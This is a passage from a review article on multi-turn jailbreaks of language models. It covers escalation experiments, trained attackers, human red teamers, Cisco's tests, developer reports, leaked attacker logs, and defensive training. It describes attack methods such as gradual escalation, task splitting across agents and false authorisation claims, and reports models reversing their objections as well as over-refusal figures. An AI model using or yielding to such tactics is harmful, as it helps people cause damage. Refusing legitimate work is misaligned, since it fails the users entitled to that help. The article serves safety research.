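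The gains are between 3 and 13 points, even though the one-turn requests used no attack. On the selected benchmark, Llama Guard classified 68.2% of the attacks against Llama-3.1-8B as successful. The new requests may have been harder, but selection probably accounts for much of the difference. Each rate for direct requests also depends on only four to seven successes out of 50.

The judges used for this benchmark were unreliable on some victim models. In a sample of replies from the DeepSeek model, Llama Guard flagged 60% of those that human reviewers considered harmless. A prompted GPT judge agreed with the reviewers on only 13.4% of that model's replies, mostly because it missed harmful ones.

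### Asking again and escalating

Li and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment for their August 2026 systematization. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public list, and tried three attacks with each. The direct attack made the request once. The persistent attack repeated it after each refusal, up to ten times, with small changes in wording. The escalating attack, Foot-In-The-Door, started with safe, related questions and moved toward the request over up to ten turns.

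All three used the same requests, victim models and judge, and DeepSeek-V3 did the writing and rephrasing. A request counted as broken if GPT-4o scored any reply at least 4 out of 5.

| Victim | Direct request | Persistent rephrasing | Gradual escalation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

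Persistence added 2 to 6 points to the direct request, while escalation added 39 to 62. Both could use ten replies, so a larger budget can't explain the difference. This is the best evidence in the literature that the content of earlier turns matters, not just their number.

The experiment still doesn't compare the best one-turn attack with the best multi-turn one. Minor rephrasing is a weak attack. The rephrased requests were also sent in a single conversation, where the victim model's earlier refusals stayed in its context and may have made it more likely to refuse again. Fresh attempts in new conversations can do much better, as Chouldechova and colleagues found by resending plain requests to Llama-2-7B. A fairer test would compare escalation with ten fresh attempts by a skilled one-turn attacker.

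Escalation also combined context with feedback, because Foot-In-The-Door adds an intermediate request when the victim model refuses. The judge may have been lenient, since Foot-In-The-Door did far worse in MT-JailBench, where three judges had to agree. Direct requests succeeded surprisingly often here against Llama-3 and DeepSeek-V3, much more often than in Neuwinger and colleagues' tests of open models, although those tests used a different list of requests.

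### Tests of context length

A long conversation might weaken a victim model's safety training whatever it contains. Li and colleagues tested this separately, with scripted attacks on seven open models. Each conversation led up to one of 50 AdvBench requests through a series of preparatory questions, which an existing dataset had labelled by how malicious they were. The three versions of each conversation had the same number of turns and differed only in the order or maliciousness of the questions. The questions grew steadily more malicious in the first version, stayed mild in the second, and came in random order in the third.

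| Victim | Rising | Mild throughout | Random order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

On average, rising questions succeeded 89% of the time, mild ones 77% and random ones 60%. Li and colleagues write that the rising order was strongest on every model, but it tied with one of the alternatives on three of them. On Qwen2, it succeeded on two more of the 50 requests than mild questions did. The clearest result is on Llama-3, where it succeeded on at least 17 more requests than either alternative.

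All three versions had the same number of turns, so length alone can't explain those gaps. But mild questions did well without escalation. Judging by the paper's figures, the success rate against Llama-3 started at zero, and mild questions raised it to 46%, over half the rate that escalation achieved. Some of the benefit may therefore come from any related conversation, with escalation adding to it on the more resistant models.

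Another test kept the final level and the number of steps fixed and changed how quickly the questions escalated. Even steps had the highest average final success rate, at 90%, compared with 71% to 85% for the other six patterns. On Llama-3, however, a pattern that saved the largest jump for the end reached 96%, compared with 68% for even steps. The same pattern reached only 28% on Qwen2, compared with 100% for even steps.

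Such experiments also appear to be unstable. Evenly rising questions scored 68% on Llama-3 and 96% on ChatGLM in this test, but rising questions scored 82% and 74% in the previous one, differences of 14 and 22 points. Both experiments used the same victim models, requests and judge, though some unreported detail may have differed. Given these shifts, only the large gaps in either table deserve much confidence.

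### How many turns a trained attacker needs

Feng and colleagues tested SEMA with limits of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 turns, and it did best with a limit of 7. This is an unusually well-controlled comparison, because the one-turn attacker was trained in the same way and with the same reward as the others. SEMA doesn't receive the victim's replies, and the judge scores only the last reply, so the extra turns gave SEMA neither feedback nor more scored attempts.

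SEMA's improvement over a single turn must come from either context or training. A small model may find a good attack more easily when it can spread the attack over several messages, even if an equally good single message exists. The drop at ten turns fits the training explanation, because it was also a failure of training. DialTree's success rate also peaked, at five turns, even though its judge counted a success at any reply, which gave longer conversations more chances to succeed.

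SEMA-Auto, by contrast, suggests that extra turns add little. Its attacker trained with a stopping threshold of 0.7 averaged 1.02 turns, so at most 2% of its conversations had a second turn. It earned almost the same validation reward as an attacker trained with a higher threshold, which used two or three turns.

Both used the same training method and reward, so this is close to the one-turn attacker that the counter-training experiments lacked. The result suggests that training can give a single message most of the benefit of a short conversation, at least for this victim.

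The result may not hold for models that are harder to jailbreak. The standard version of SEMA-Auto trained against Llama-3.1-8B, which is easy enough to jailbreak that rewards were already close to the maximum of 1, so a second or third turn could add little. Testing whether one message is enough against a model such as Claude Haiku 4.5 would require training attackers against it with low and high thresholds, then comparing their success rates under an independent judge.

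In the turn-count test, SEMA's attacker was also a smaller model than SEMA-Auto's, and a stronger attacker may need fewer turns to create the same context.

### Replaying only the last messages

An attacker may need many turns to find an attack that works in few. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, measured how much of a finished conversation its last messages depend on. They removed the earliest messages, sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation, and let the victim write new replies. If the original attack reached score $v$ and its last $k$ messages reach score $\tilde{v}_k$ on their own, the effective horizon is

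$$H = \min\{k : \tilde{v}_k \ge v - \epsilon\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small permitted loss. In one five-turn attack with a final score of 5, the last message alone scored 4 and the last two together scored 5. Its effective horizon is therefore 2, or 40% of its length.

The researchers applied this test to successful attacks by X-Teaming on Llama-3.3-70B and by TROJail on Llama-3.1-8B. On average, attacks of three or more turns needed 50% to 60% of their messages. In a larger sample of 111 five-turn attacks by X-Teaming, the average was 51%, or about 2.6 messages. Among two-turn attacks, the last message alone was enough in 54% of cases for X-Teaming and 64% for TROJail.

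This agrees with He and colleagues' deletion test, in which about half of the turns in successful conversations were redundant. Both results suggest that attacks need less context than published turn counts imply. However, the average five-turn attack still needed two or three messages, so the results don't suggest that one is usually enough.

The replay test probably makes attacks look more compressible than they are, because it accepts the shortest version that works once. Suppose a five-turn attack always works in full, while each shorter version works only 20% of the time. At least one of the four shorter versions would succeed in 59% of cases, and the test would count the attack as compressible. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that repeated replays would give more robust estimates.

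They also tested whether unneeded context weakens an attack. X-Teaming and ActorBreaker attacked six victim models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and each failed five-turn attack got up to five more turns. The attacker continued from the end of the conversation, returned to its highest-scoring turn with the full history before it, or returned to that turn with only the messages needed to recover its score.

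| Continued from | Gain for X-Teaming | Gain for ActorBreaker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of the failed conversation | +8.8 points | +14.2 points |
| Best turn, full history | +10.5 points | +14.2 points |
| Best turn, shortened history | +17.4 points | +19.2 points |

The shortened history helped X-Teaming even though it used slightly fewer victim replies per request, 16.3 on average compared with 16.6 for the full history. For ActorBreaker, it used about 40% more replies, so extra attempts may explain part of that gain. The X-Teaming result is good evidence that old messages can hinder an attacker, which may be another reason why attacks with ten turns do worse than attacks with five or seven.

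### What the attacker learns from the replies

Replaying a finished attack or folding it into one turn can't measure the effect of feedback, because the messages already reflect whatever the attacker learned. Li and colleagues came closer by comparing three versions of X-Teaming, all limited to seven turns and the same number of retries. The first followed a single fixed plan. The second had several plans and chose among them using the scores of earlier replies. The third also had several plans, but a language model read the whole conversation before deciding what to do.

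The three versions had average success rates of 51%, 60% and 74% across four victims, and they ranked in the same order on every victim. The second version added both feedback and a larger choice of plans, so the rise from 51% to 60% doesn't separate their effects. The rise from 60% to 74% is more informative because both versions had several plans and received scores. The attacker apparently learned more from reading the full replies than from the scores, although the last version also had a more capable decision-maker.

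An attacker can also use feedback to decide when to stop. On HarmBench, SEMA-Auto led the static SEMA by about 15 points across five ordinary victims when only the last reply counted, but by only 5 when a success at any turn counted. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from stopping at the right moment rather than from better messages, though it also needed fewer turns to succeed.

Wei and colleagues looked for the value of earlier turns in training. TROJail gives every message the same credit for the final reply. Their variant keeps full credit for the messages within the effective horizon and multiplies the credit of earlier ones by a factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1:

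$$\text{credit}_t = \begin{cases} \beta \times \text{advantage of the final reply} & \text{before the effective horizon,} \\ \text{advantage of the final reply} & \text{within it.} \end{cases}$$

If early messages contributed nothing, $\beta = 0$ should work best. Setting $\beta$ to 0 raised ASR@3 in five of nine combinations of victim and request list and lowered it in the other four. When the researchers instead chose a $\beta$ of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 for each victim based on its HarmBench results, ASR@3 rose in all nine, by 6.9 points on average. They conclude that early messages deserve some credit because they may help the attacker discover the later ones.

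The pattern is too erratic to firmly support that conclusion. Against Llama-3.1-8B on one list, ASR@3 was 90.2% with $\beta = 0.1$, 73.8% with 0.2 and 58.8% with 0.3, compared with 84.4% for TROJail's original rule. Against Qwen2.5-7B, 0.3 worked best and 0.1 did worse than the original rule on all three lists. The reported margins of error come from repeated tests of each trained attacker, so they don't cover variation between training runs. An attacker from a lucky training run would score well on HarmBench and then on the other lists too, so the gains could partly come from choosing the best attacker from several runs.

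## Human testers and chatbots in public use

Models and scripts wrote most of the attacks described so far. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind *SoK*, used human testers instead in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. They reported a very large gap between one-turn tests and human conversations, but as in several of the experiments above, the two differed in more than the number of turns.

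### Professional testers against defended models

The team at Scale AI, a data company, used experienced red teamers. Most had tested at least three leading language models before release. All had university degrees, and a minority had some university-level experience in chemistry, biology or cybersecurity. They worked in an ordinary chat window, saw only the text of the replies, and could use as many turns as they liked within 30 minutes per request.

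The team tested four versions of Llama-3-8B, each with a different defence, on 240 requests from HarmBench. Three of the defences (RR, LAT and CYGNET) act on the model's internal activations, while DERTA trains the model on its outputs. For comparison, the team also ran six automated one-turn attacks on three of the models and counted a request as a success for the attacks if any of the six worked.

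On those three models, the human testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined. The team did not run the automated attacks on CYGNET because it was closed. People succeeded on 70.4% of requests against it, while its developers had reported 0% for the automated attacks they tried. Li, Han and colleagues warn against comparing those two figures directly. CYGNET had held up better than RR against automated attacks but did worse against people, so the automated results did not show which of the two defences was stronger against people.

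False successes are probably rare in the human results. Each one had to satisfy the tester, a second person and finally GPT-4o.

The harder problem is that the human testers and automated attacks differed in skill and time as well as in number of turns. A tester could spend half an hour on one request, read every reply and change approach. If the first tester only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. Two of the automated attacks had the advantage of being able to use the model's parameters. The study did not include a group of equally skilled people limited to one message per conversation, which its authors suggest as future work.

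Testers used more than one turn in 91.6% of the successful HarmBench conversations. This is how people work when nobody limits the number of turns, and a single message might have been enough in some of those cases. Ha and colleagues later converted the study's 537 successful conversations into single messages, which worked about as often on average. But the four models they attacked did not have these defences, and a defence that stops a long single message might still fail against the original conversation.

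The study also tested whether people could recover knowledge from a model that had gone through unlearning, which is training meant to erase a subject, in this case biology with dangerous uses. The testers had no technical experience in biosecurity and found 30 minutes too short, so the researchers removed the time limit. After 240 hours of work in total, the testers' success rate was 25.6 percentage points above that of the six automated attacks combined, but lower than human testers' success rate on any of the HarmBench models. The researchers suspect that an attacker needs to know the subject to recover highly technical knowledge.

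Biosecurity experts have since tested chatbots themselves. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), which carries a New York Times report, describes tests by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. He often plays a version of himself, a scientist exploring virology. Such transcripts are valuable because an expert can recognise a useful answer when most testers and judges can't. But selected transcripts don't show how often an attempt succeeds or whether a direct question would have worked too.

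### Cisco's tests of commercial models

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported on a similar test by Cisco, a company that sells AI security products. According to Constantin's (2026) account of the report, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, Cisco's researchers got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to give information about biological weapons within five turns by gradually steering the conversation around the models' restrictions.

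The headline of Constantin's article says attack success rates "hit 88%". That figure matches the top of the range in an earlier Cisco report, which covers many kinds of harm. Cisco's 88% was for a version of Grok, which was not one of the three chatbots in the biology test. The figure should not be read as a success rate for requests about biological weapons. The biology test is evidence that such conversations exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

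The earlier report, Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, gives much more detail. Cisco tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each received 2,006 one-turn prompts and, on average, about 466 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. These are the results for nine of the models:

| Victim | One-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
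| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 looked about equally safe in the one-turn tests, but the multi-turn attacks worked on GPT-5.4 more than twice as often. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of all 15 models, although its one-turn result placed it among the weaker ones.

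The three Nova models have multi-turn rates 26 to 35 points lower than their one-turn rates. By the subset argument, that difference must come from the particular attacks and requests in each set. The one-turn prompts use templates such as posing as another AI, and Cisco chose many of them because they tend to succeed. The multi-turn attacks use five other strategies, including role-play and Crescendo. This mismatch could also account for part of the gap in models with higher multi-turn rates than one-turn rates. Conley and Chang call the design "comparative rather than causal".

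Attack success depended far more on the target model than on the attacker's strategy. Averaged over all models, success rates ranged only from 20.0% for Crescendo to 29.9% for role-play. Within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79.5 percentage points apart. Turning on reasoning halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok, but someone who uses Grok through another company's product might not know whether reasoning is on.

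Success rates also varied with the subject of the request. Multi-turn attacks succeeded on 46 of 75 attempts in the category "murder", but on only 2 of 54 in "bomb threats". Some categories have little to do with physical danger, such as "branded content", where the rate was 48%. A single rate for a model therefore averages over requests with very different stakes. Most combinations of model and category had only five attacks.

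Cisco used its own pipeline to label which attacks had succeeded. The report does not recheck those labels, and it excludes from its scope the mix of human and automated review and how well the reviewers agreed. The error margins are probably too narrow because the calculation treats attacks as independent. Cisco counts 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, and attacks in the same conversation are likely to succeed or fail together.

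Cisco also has a commercial reason to find weaknesses. It tested open models in November 2025 with its own assessment tool, AI Defense, and concluded that multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as one-turn attacks, according to IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025). Multi-turn success rates in those tests ranged from 25.86% to 92.78%, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*. In its 2026 report, Cisco suggests that buyers commission independent multi-turn tests before they deploy a model. This commercial interest doesn't make the results wrong, and Cisco published the Nova figures even though they complicate its message. But an outside team would need the prompts and labels to check the results.

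Attacks can also succeed more often than Cisco's did. Cisco's multi-turn attacks succeeded on 13.5% of attempts against Claude Haiku 4.5, while a counter-trained attacker reached more than 60% on the same model.

### What developers report about their own chatbots

In the system card, a long safety report, for Claude Mythos 5.1 from September 2026, Anthropic reports that the model responded badly to harmful one-turn requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In multi-turn tests it did about as well as its predecessor, so those tests alone would not have shown the decline.

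Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 behaves similarly to the previous version, Opus 4.8, in multi-turn conversations, with one qualitative problem. In some conversations about reducing the harm of risky behaviour, its replies were longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted. Counting refusals would not detect this problem, because it was reasonable for the model to answer but it said too much.

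Such tests also go out of date. For Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic revised its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with changes in attackers' behavior. Such revisions are good practice, but they make results from successive cards harder to compare.

The Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 cards both report that the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, improved the handling of harmful requests. For Opus 5, this held in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. Cisco's tests and those of Feng and colleagues left out such instructions, so they are closer to attacks through the API than to attacks on the chat site.

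Anthropic's most capable models also have filters outside the model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, whereas organisations have to apply for Mythos. A jailbreak success rate measured on one may therefore not apply to the other. Sensitive queries to the earlier Fable 5 went to a weaker model, which happened in under 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*.

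A filter like this can work very well against an attack that its developers know about. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that in over 99% of cases, a new classifier blocked the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls on the models. The figure doesn't show how well the classifier would block techniques that nobody has reported yet.

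Filters also block legitimate work, which limits how strict a developer can make them. Constantin's article on the Cisco test mentions that Claude turned away researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control during a hantavirus outbreak. In August 2026, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still blocked work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Test results from before that change may no longer apply to the product.

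Long conversations can weaken safeguards even when nobody is attacking. OpenAI acknowledged this about ChatGPT in 2025, in a statement about users in distress.

### What attackers type

Researchers at Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, have read prompts that real attackers wrote to AI coding tools. These tools save logs of prompts on the user's computer, and some attackers exposed their logs online by mistake. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published by Cisco Talos in August 2026, describes people who used AI to write malicious software, run criminal operations and search for security flaws.

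The attackers held long conversations, mostly because the work took many steps. Often they simply claimed to own the equipment, or said the task was part of a hacking competition or a bug bounty (a programme that pays people for finding flaws). Talos found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. The models usually accepted the attackers' claims without proof. A commentary on the Mythos 5.1 system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, identifies the same relative weakness in that model, which tends to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify.

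In one case, a user with little programming knowledge asked for a tool to test a home network's defences against a flood of traffic, and the model supplied it. The model began to object when later messages made the real use clear, but by then the user apparently controlled nearly 2,000 hijacked televisions. A judge that scored the conversation on the last replies alone could have recorded a successful refusal, even though the model had already supplied a working tool.

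In another case, a model described a bulk email operation as close to phishing. The user then claimed, without evidence, that the recipients were former customers. The model reversed its judgement and invented an explanation for facts that contradicted the claim. The user did this with a few plain sentences and no trained attacker model. This is a multi-turn jailbreak in the ordinary sense, because the model first objected and then gave way.

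Some attackers split a project across several sessions and files instead of building up context, so that no single request looked harmful. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) also reports that attackers started new sessions mid-task to get around restrictions. A new session removes the evidence of what the task is for. Mascellino (2026), in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, describes an automated version called Hephaestus, which gave more than a dozen AI agents separate roles so that none held the whole objective. Neither a benchmark that follows one whole conversation nor a filter that reads one conversation at a time can detect this kind of attack.

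Some people did not need to persuade the model. When a commercial model refused, one attacker switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task.

We can't determine from the logs what share of misuse takes any of these forms. The logs come from people careless enough to leave them exposed, and more skilled attackers may work differently. Most are also from coding tools, where a request to find a flaw looks the same whether the user is a criminal or a professional. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that the models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who do this work for a living.

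Developers see a different sample of attempted misuse. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked attempts to use Claude for cyberattacks, surveillance, and research that could have led to biological weapons (ABC7 Chicago, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, 2026). According to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026), the biology part consists of five cases, all involving scientists. A scientist with a plausible research purpose may not need a jailbreak, because it is hard for the developer to judge what the research is for.

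Hundreds of users reportedly asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons in the year after the summer of 2025. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, adds that some received step-by-step answers that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. The article doesn't separate people who used a multi-turn attack from people who simply asked, and a developer can count only the misuse it notices.

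### From a judged success to real harm

A benchmark attacker can fail as often as it likes. A real one may lose the account, as the users whom OpenAI suspended did. Suppose each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability $b$. An attacker who makes up to ten attempts from one account then succeeds with probability

$$0.1 \times \frac{1 - q^{10}}{1 - q}, \qquad q = 0.9 \times (1-b),$$

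where $q$ is the chance that an attempt fails without leading to a ban. With no bans this is 65%, the ordinary ASR@10 for equally hard requests. It falls to 55% if 5% of failures lead to a ban, and to 18% if half of them do. Bans therefore do most to stop attackers who need many attempts. They do little against a trained attacker that succeeds more than half the time on the first attempt, or against someone who can open new accounts. They don't affect a person who runs an open model at home. A ban can also come after the user already has the answer, as the OpenAI cases suggest.

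An answer must also be correct to cause harm. Judges seldom check this, so they can count a confident reply as a successful jailbreak although a mistake makes it useless. Even a correct answer may add nothing to what a search engine provides, as Mazeika and colleagues worried when they built HarmBench. The Decoder calls it an open question whether chatbots create new risks or only make existing information easier to find.

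Researchers at Anthropic argue that chatbots differ from the internet in the assistance they can give. The internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and a website can't help in real time when someone gets stuck on an unfamiliar procedure. If they are right, the danger lies in conversations where the user keeps coming back with problems and the chatbot keeps solving them. The benchmarks discussed here miss most of this danger because they don't test whether the chatbot would keep helping for two weeks after its first answer.

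The user's skill is another limit. Talos found that novices ended up with working tools they couldn't improve, while skilled attackers built systems that astonished the researchers. Skill probably matters in biology too, because written instructions leave out much of what people learn only by doing laboratory work. In Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, some scientists caution that a chatbot's answer is a long way from a working weapon. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) reports that developers said the same tests had used older models and that the answers did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm.

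Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute that reassurance in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that safety assessments rely too much on unwritten, tacit knowledge as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. One case can't establish how often amateurs succeed, particularly in a different science, but it shows that a determined amateur may get past a barrier that stops most people.

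A more direct way to measure the danger is to give people a difficult task and see how much the model helps. Anthropic did this with expert teams for Claude Mythos 5.2 (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). In one scenario, involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

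These numbers are rough because the time savings are estimates and the participants judged their own dependence on the model. But they measure how much the model helped, which an attack success rate leaves out. Jailbreaking a model that saves an expert three weeks matters much more than jailbreaking one that repeats what is in an encyclopedia, even if both count as one success out of 159.

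## Experiments that train chatbots against multi-turn attacks

Developers can also use attack conversations to train a chatbot. A model may refuse harmful requests made in a single message but comply when an attack is spread over several turns. If it resists both kinds of attack after training on these conversations, the one-turn tests had missed a weakness that training could fix.

The attack success rate can also fall after training because the model has learned to recognise only the one attack it trained on, or to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. To rule out the first explanation, researchers need to test the model on attacks it wasn't trained on, ideally from an attacker trained against the finished model. They also need to test it on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to rule out the second.

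### How attack conversations become training data

Researchers usually run an attack, keep the conversations, and replace the harmful replies with safe ones. Jiang and colleagues did this with their Red Queen scenarios, then used DPO to train models to prefer the safe replies to the harmful ones. They reported an attack success rate below 1% after training, but they measured it on the same attack that had supplied the training data.

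Ren and colleagues released a similar collection, SafeMTData, which pairs ActorAttack's messages with refusals. *X-Boundary* (2025) adapts it for training methods that also need examples of harmful replies. Its researchers sent the messages to a DeepSeek model and kept the replies that HarmBench's classifier labelled harmful. They then mixed one part attack data with two parts ordinary instructions, so that training also included helpful answers.

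SafeMTData places the refusal at the first turn where the model would otherwise start giving harmful content. Refusing earlier would teach the model to turn away harmless questions, and refusing only at the end would leave earlier harmful replies uncorrected.

Rahman and colleagues tested how well this protection carries over to other attacks. They list these success rates for Llama-3-8B:

| Attack | Original model | After training on SafeMTData |
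| --- | --- | --- |
| Crescendo | 60.0% | 12.0% |
| ActorAttack | 79.0% | 21.4% |
| X-Teaming | 85.5% | 91.8% |

The training helped against ActorAttack and Crescendo but not against X-Teaming, which was new at the time. Rahman and colleagues had also chosen X-Teaming's number of turns, plans and retries by trying it on this trained model, so the attack was mildly adapted to it. Testing the model with only the two older attacks would have made it seem fairly safe.

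The X-Teaming paper introduced XGuard-Train, a larger collection than SafeMTData, with 30,000 conversations based on 10,000 harmful behaviours. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, attacks succeeded 80.5% of the time against the baseline, 49.1% after training with SafeMTData and 22.6% after training with XGuard-Train. X-Teaming generated the XGuard-Train conversations, so any test that includes X-Teaming attacks favours models trained on them.

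### Does the training data need conversations?

*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) compares the two kinds of training fairly directly on OLMoE, an open model that sends each piece of text through a few of its many specialised parts. Under attack by X-Teaming, the original model scored 0 for harmlessness. Safety training designed for single messages raised the score to 0.20, and a version that used whole X-Teaming conversations raised it to between 0.45 and 0.55. The over-refusal score was 0.17 for both the original model and the single-message version and 0.19 for the conversation version, and general ability hardly changed.

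Training on conversations therefore fixed much of the vulnerability that remained after training on single messages, with little downside. But the training conversations came from X-Teaming, the same attack used in the test, so some of the improvement may be specific to that attack.

Other evidence suggests that the training method can matter as much as the data. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained five open models on 400 harmful requests, each with one safe and one harmful reply, and used no conversations at all. (Their method is unrelated to He and colleagues' attacker of the same name.) They then ran seven multi-turn attacks. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B, calculated from the rates for the separate attacks:

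| Training on the 400 examples | Average multi-turn ASR |
| --- | --- |
| None | 59.9% |
| Imitating the safe replies | 60.3% |
| DPO | 58.9% |
| Li, Li and colleagues' method | 27.1% |

Two standard training methods barely reduced the success rate of multi-turn attacks, while a third method more than halved it using the same training examples. The lack of conversations in those examples therefore doesn't fully explain why the standard methods failed.

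The new method gives some words in the safe reply more weight than others. It compares the original model with a copy from which researchers have removed the tendency to refuse. If $y_j$ is the $j$-th token (a word or part of a word) of the safe reply, its immediate score is

$$r_j = \log p_{\text{original}}(y_j) - \log p_{\text{no refusal}}(y_j).$$

A high score means that the token is typical of refusing. Each token also receives part of the credit of those after it:

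$$G_j = r_j + \lambda\, G_{j+1}.$$

If a reply begins "I cannot help", with immediate scores of 0.1, 2.0 and 0.4, the totals with $\lambda = 0.5$ are 1.2, 2.2 and 0.4, ignoring any later tokens. The score for "I" rises from 0.1 to 1.2 because it starts the refusal. Assigning credit to the tokens in a reply is much like assigning credit to the turns in an attack. With $\lambda = 0$, which ignores later tokens, the average success rate was 43.6%.

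The other half of the method applies to the harmful reply. It picks the positions where the model has moved furthest toward the harmful text, and lowers the probability of both the harmful token and its likely substitutes.

Li, Li and colleagues also work out when training on single messages can protect a conversation. Let $R$ be the expected number of unsafe replies during an attack on the trained model, and $B$ a measure of the risk that the original model would pose in the same contexts. Then, under their assumptions,

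$$R \le \left[1 - \rho\left(1 - e^{2\varepsilon - \Delta}\right)\right] B + L.$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of that risk in contexts covered by a training example with the same harmful aim, $\Delta$ is how strongly training suppressed unsafe text on those examples, and $\varepsilon$ is how differently the models behave in a conversation and on the matching example. $L$ is any risk that training added elsewhere. With $\rho = 0.8$, $\Delta = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the bracket is about 0.31. When $\varepsilon$ is large, the bound guarantees no improvement. Even a small bound doesn't prove that the trained model is safer than the original, because an attack would have led the original into different conversations.

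The training also made Llama-3.1-8B refuse more harmless requests. Its refusal rate on the safe prompts in XSTest, which sound alarming but are harmless, rose from 5.5% to 17.2%. With a milder setting, the model refused 12.2% of them, and the average attack success rate was 31.3%. With a rival method, W-DOOR, it refused about as many (11.8%), but 59.3% of attacks succeeded, so extra caution on such prompts can't explain the whole improvement.

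Some of the published numbers need checking. Without the defence, the attack success rates for Qwen-3.5-27B and Llama-3.1-8B are identical on all seven attacks, presumably because of a copying error, and several figures for rival methods are exactly the same for different models. Five of the attacks could respond to the trained model's replies, but none had been trained against it. X-Teaming still succeeded 76.7% of the time against the trained Qwen-3.5-9B.

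### Training on the turns that mattered

He and colleagues reused for defence the method that had credited individual turns in their attacker's training. They had the trained attacker pursue 5,000 harmful requests and collected 4,464 conversations in which it succeeded. They then deleted turns one at a time, as they had when training the attacker, and found 2,528 earlier turns that the attacks needed to succeed.

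A classifier then separated replies that were harmful in themselves from harmless ones that had helped the attack. A language model rewrote the harmful replies, including the last reply of every successful attack, as refusals or safe alternatives. It rewrote the harmless ones to remain useful but leave out details that could help with misuse later. He and colleagues used about 7,000 pairs of original and rewritten replies to train Qwen2.5-7B with DPO to prefer the rewritten ones.

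They compared the result with SafeMTData and with MUSE-D, a defence built from conversations that MUSE-A, another multi-turn attack, generated. The last column gives the success rate of disguised one-turn requests.

| Training data | ActorAttack | MUSE-A | TRACE | One turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.2% | 51.6% | 87.8% | 36.4% |
| SafeMTData | 3.1% | 9.4% | 28.3% | 41.8% |
| MUSE-D | 30.8% | 6.3% | 50.9% | 13.4% |
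| TRACE, harmful replies only | 17.6% | 1.3% | 10.1% | 8.0% |
| TRACE, both kinds of reply | 15.7% | 1.9% | 9.4% | 7.7% |

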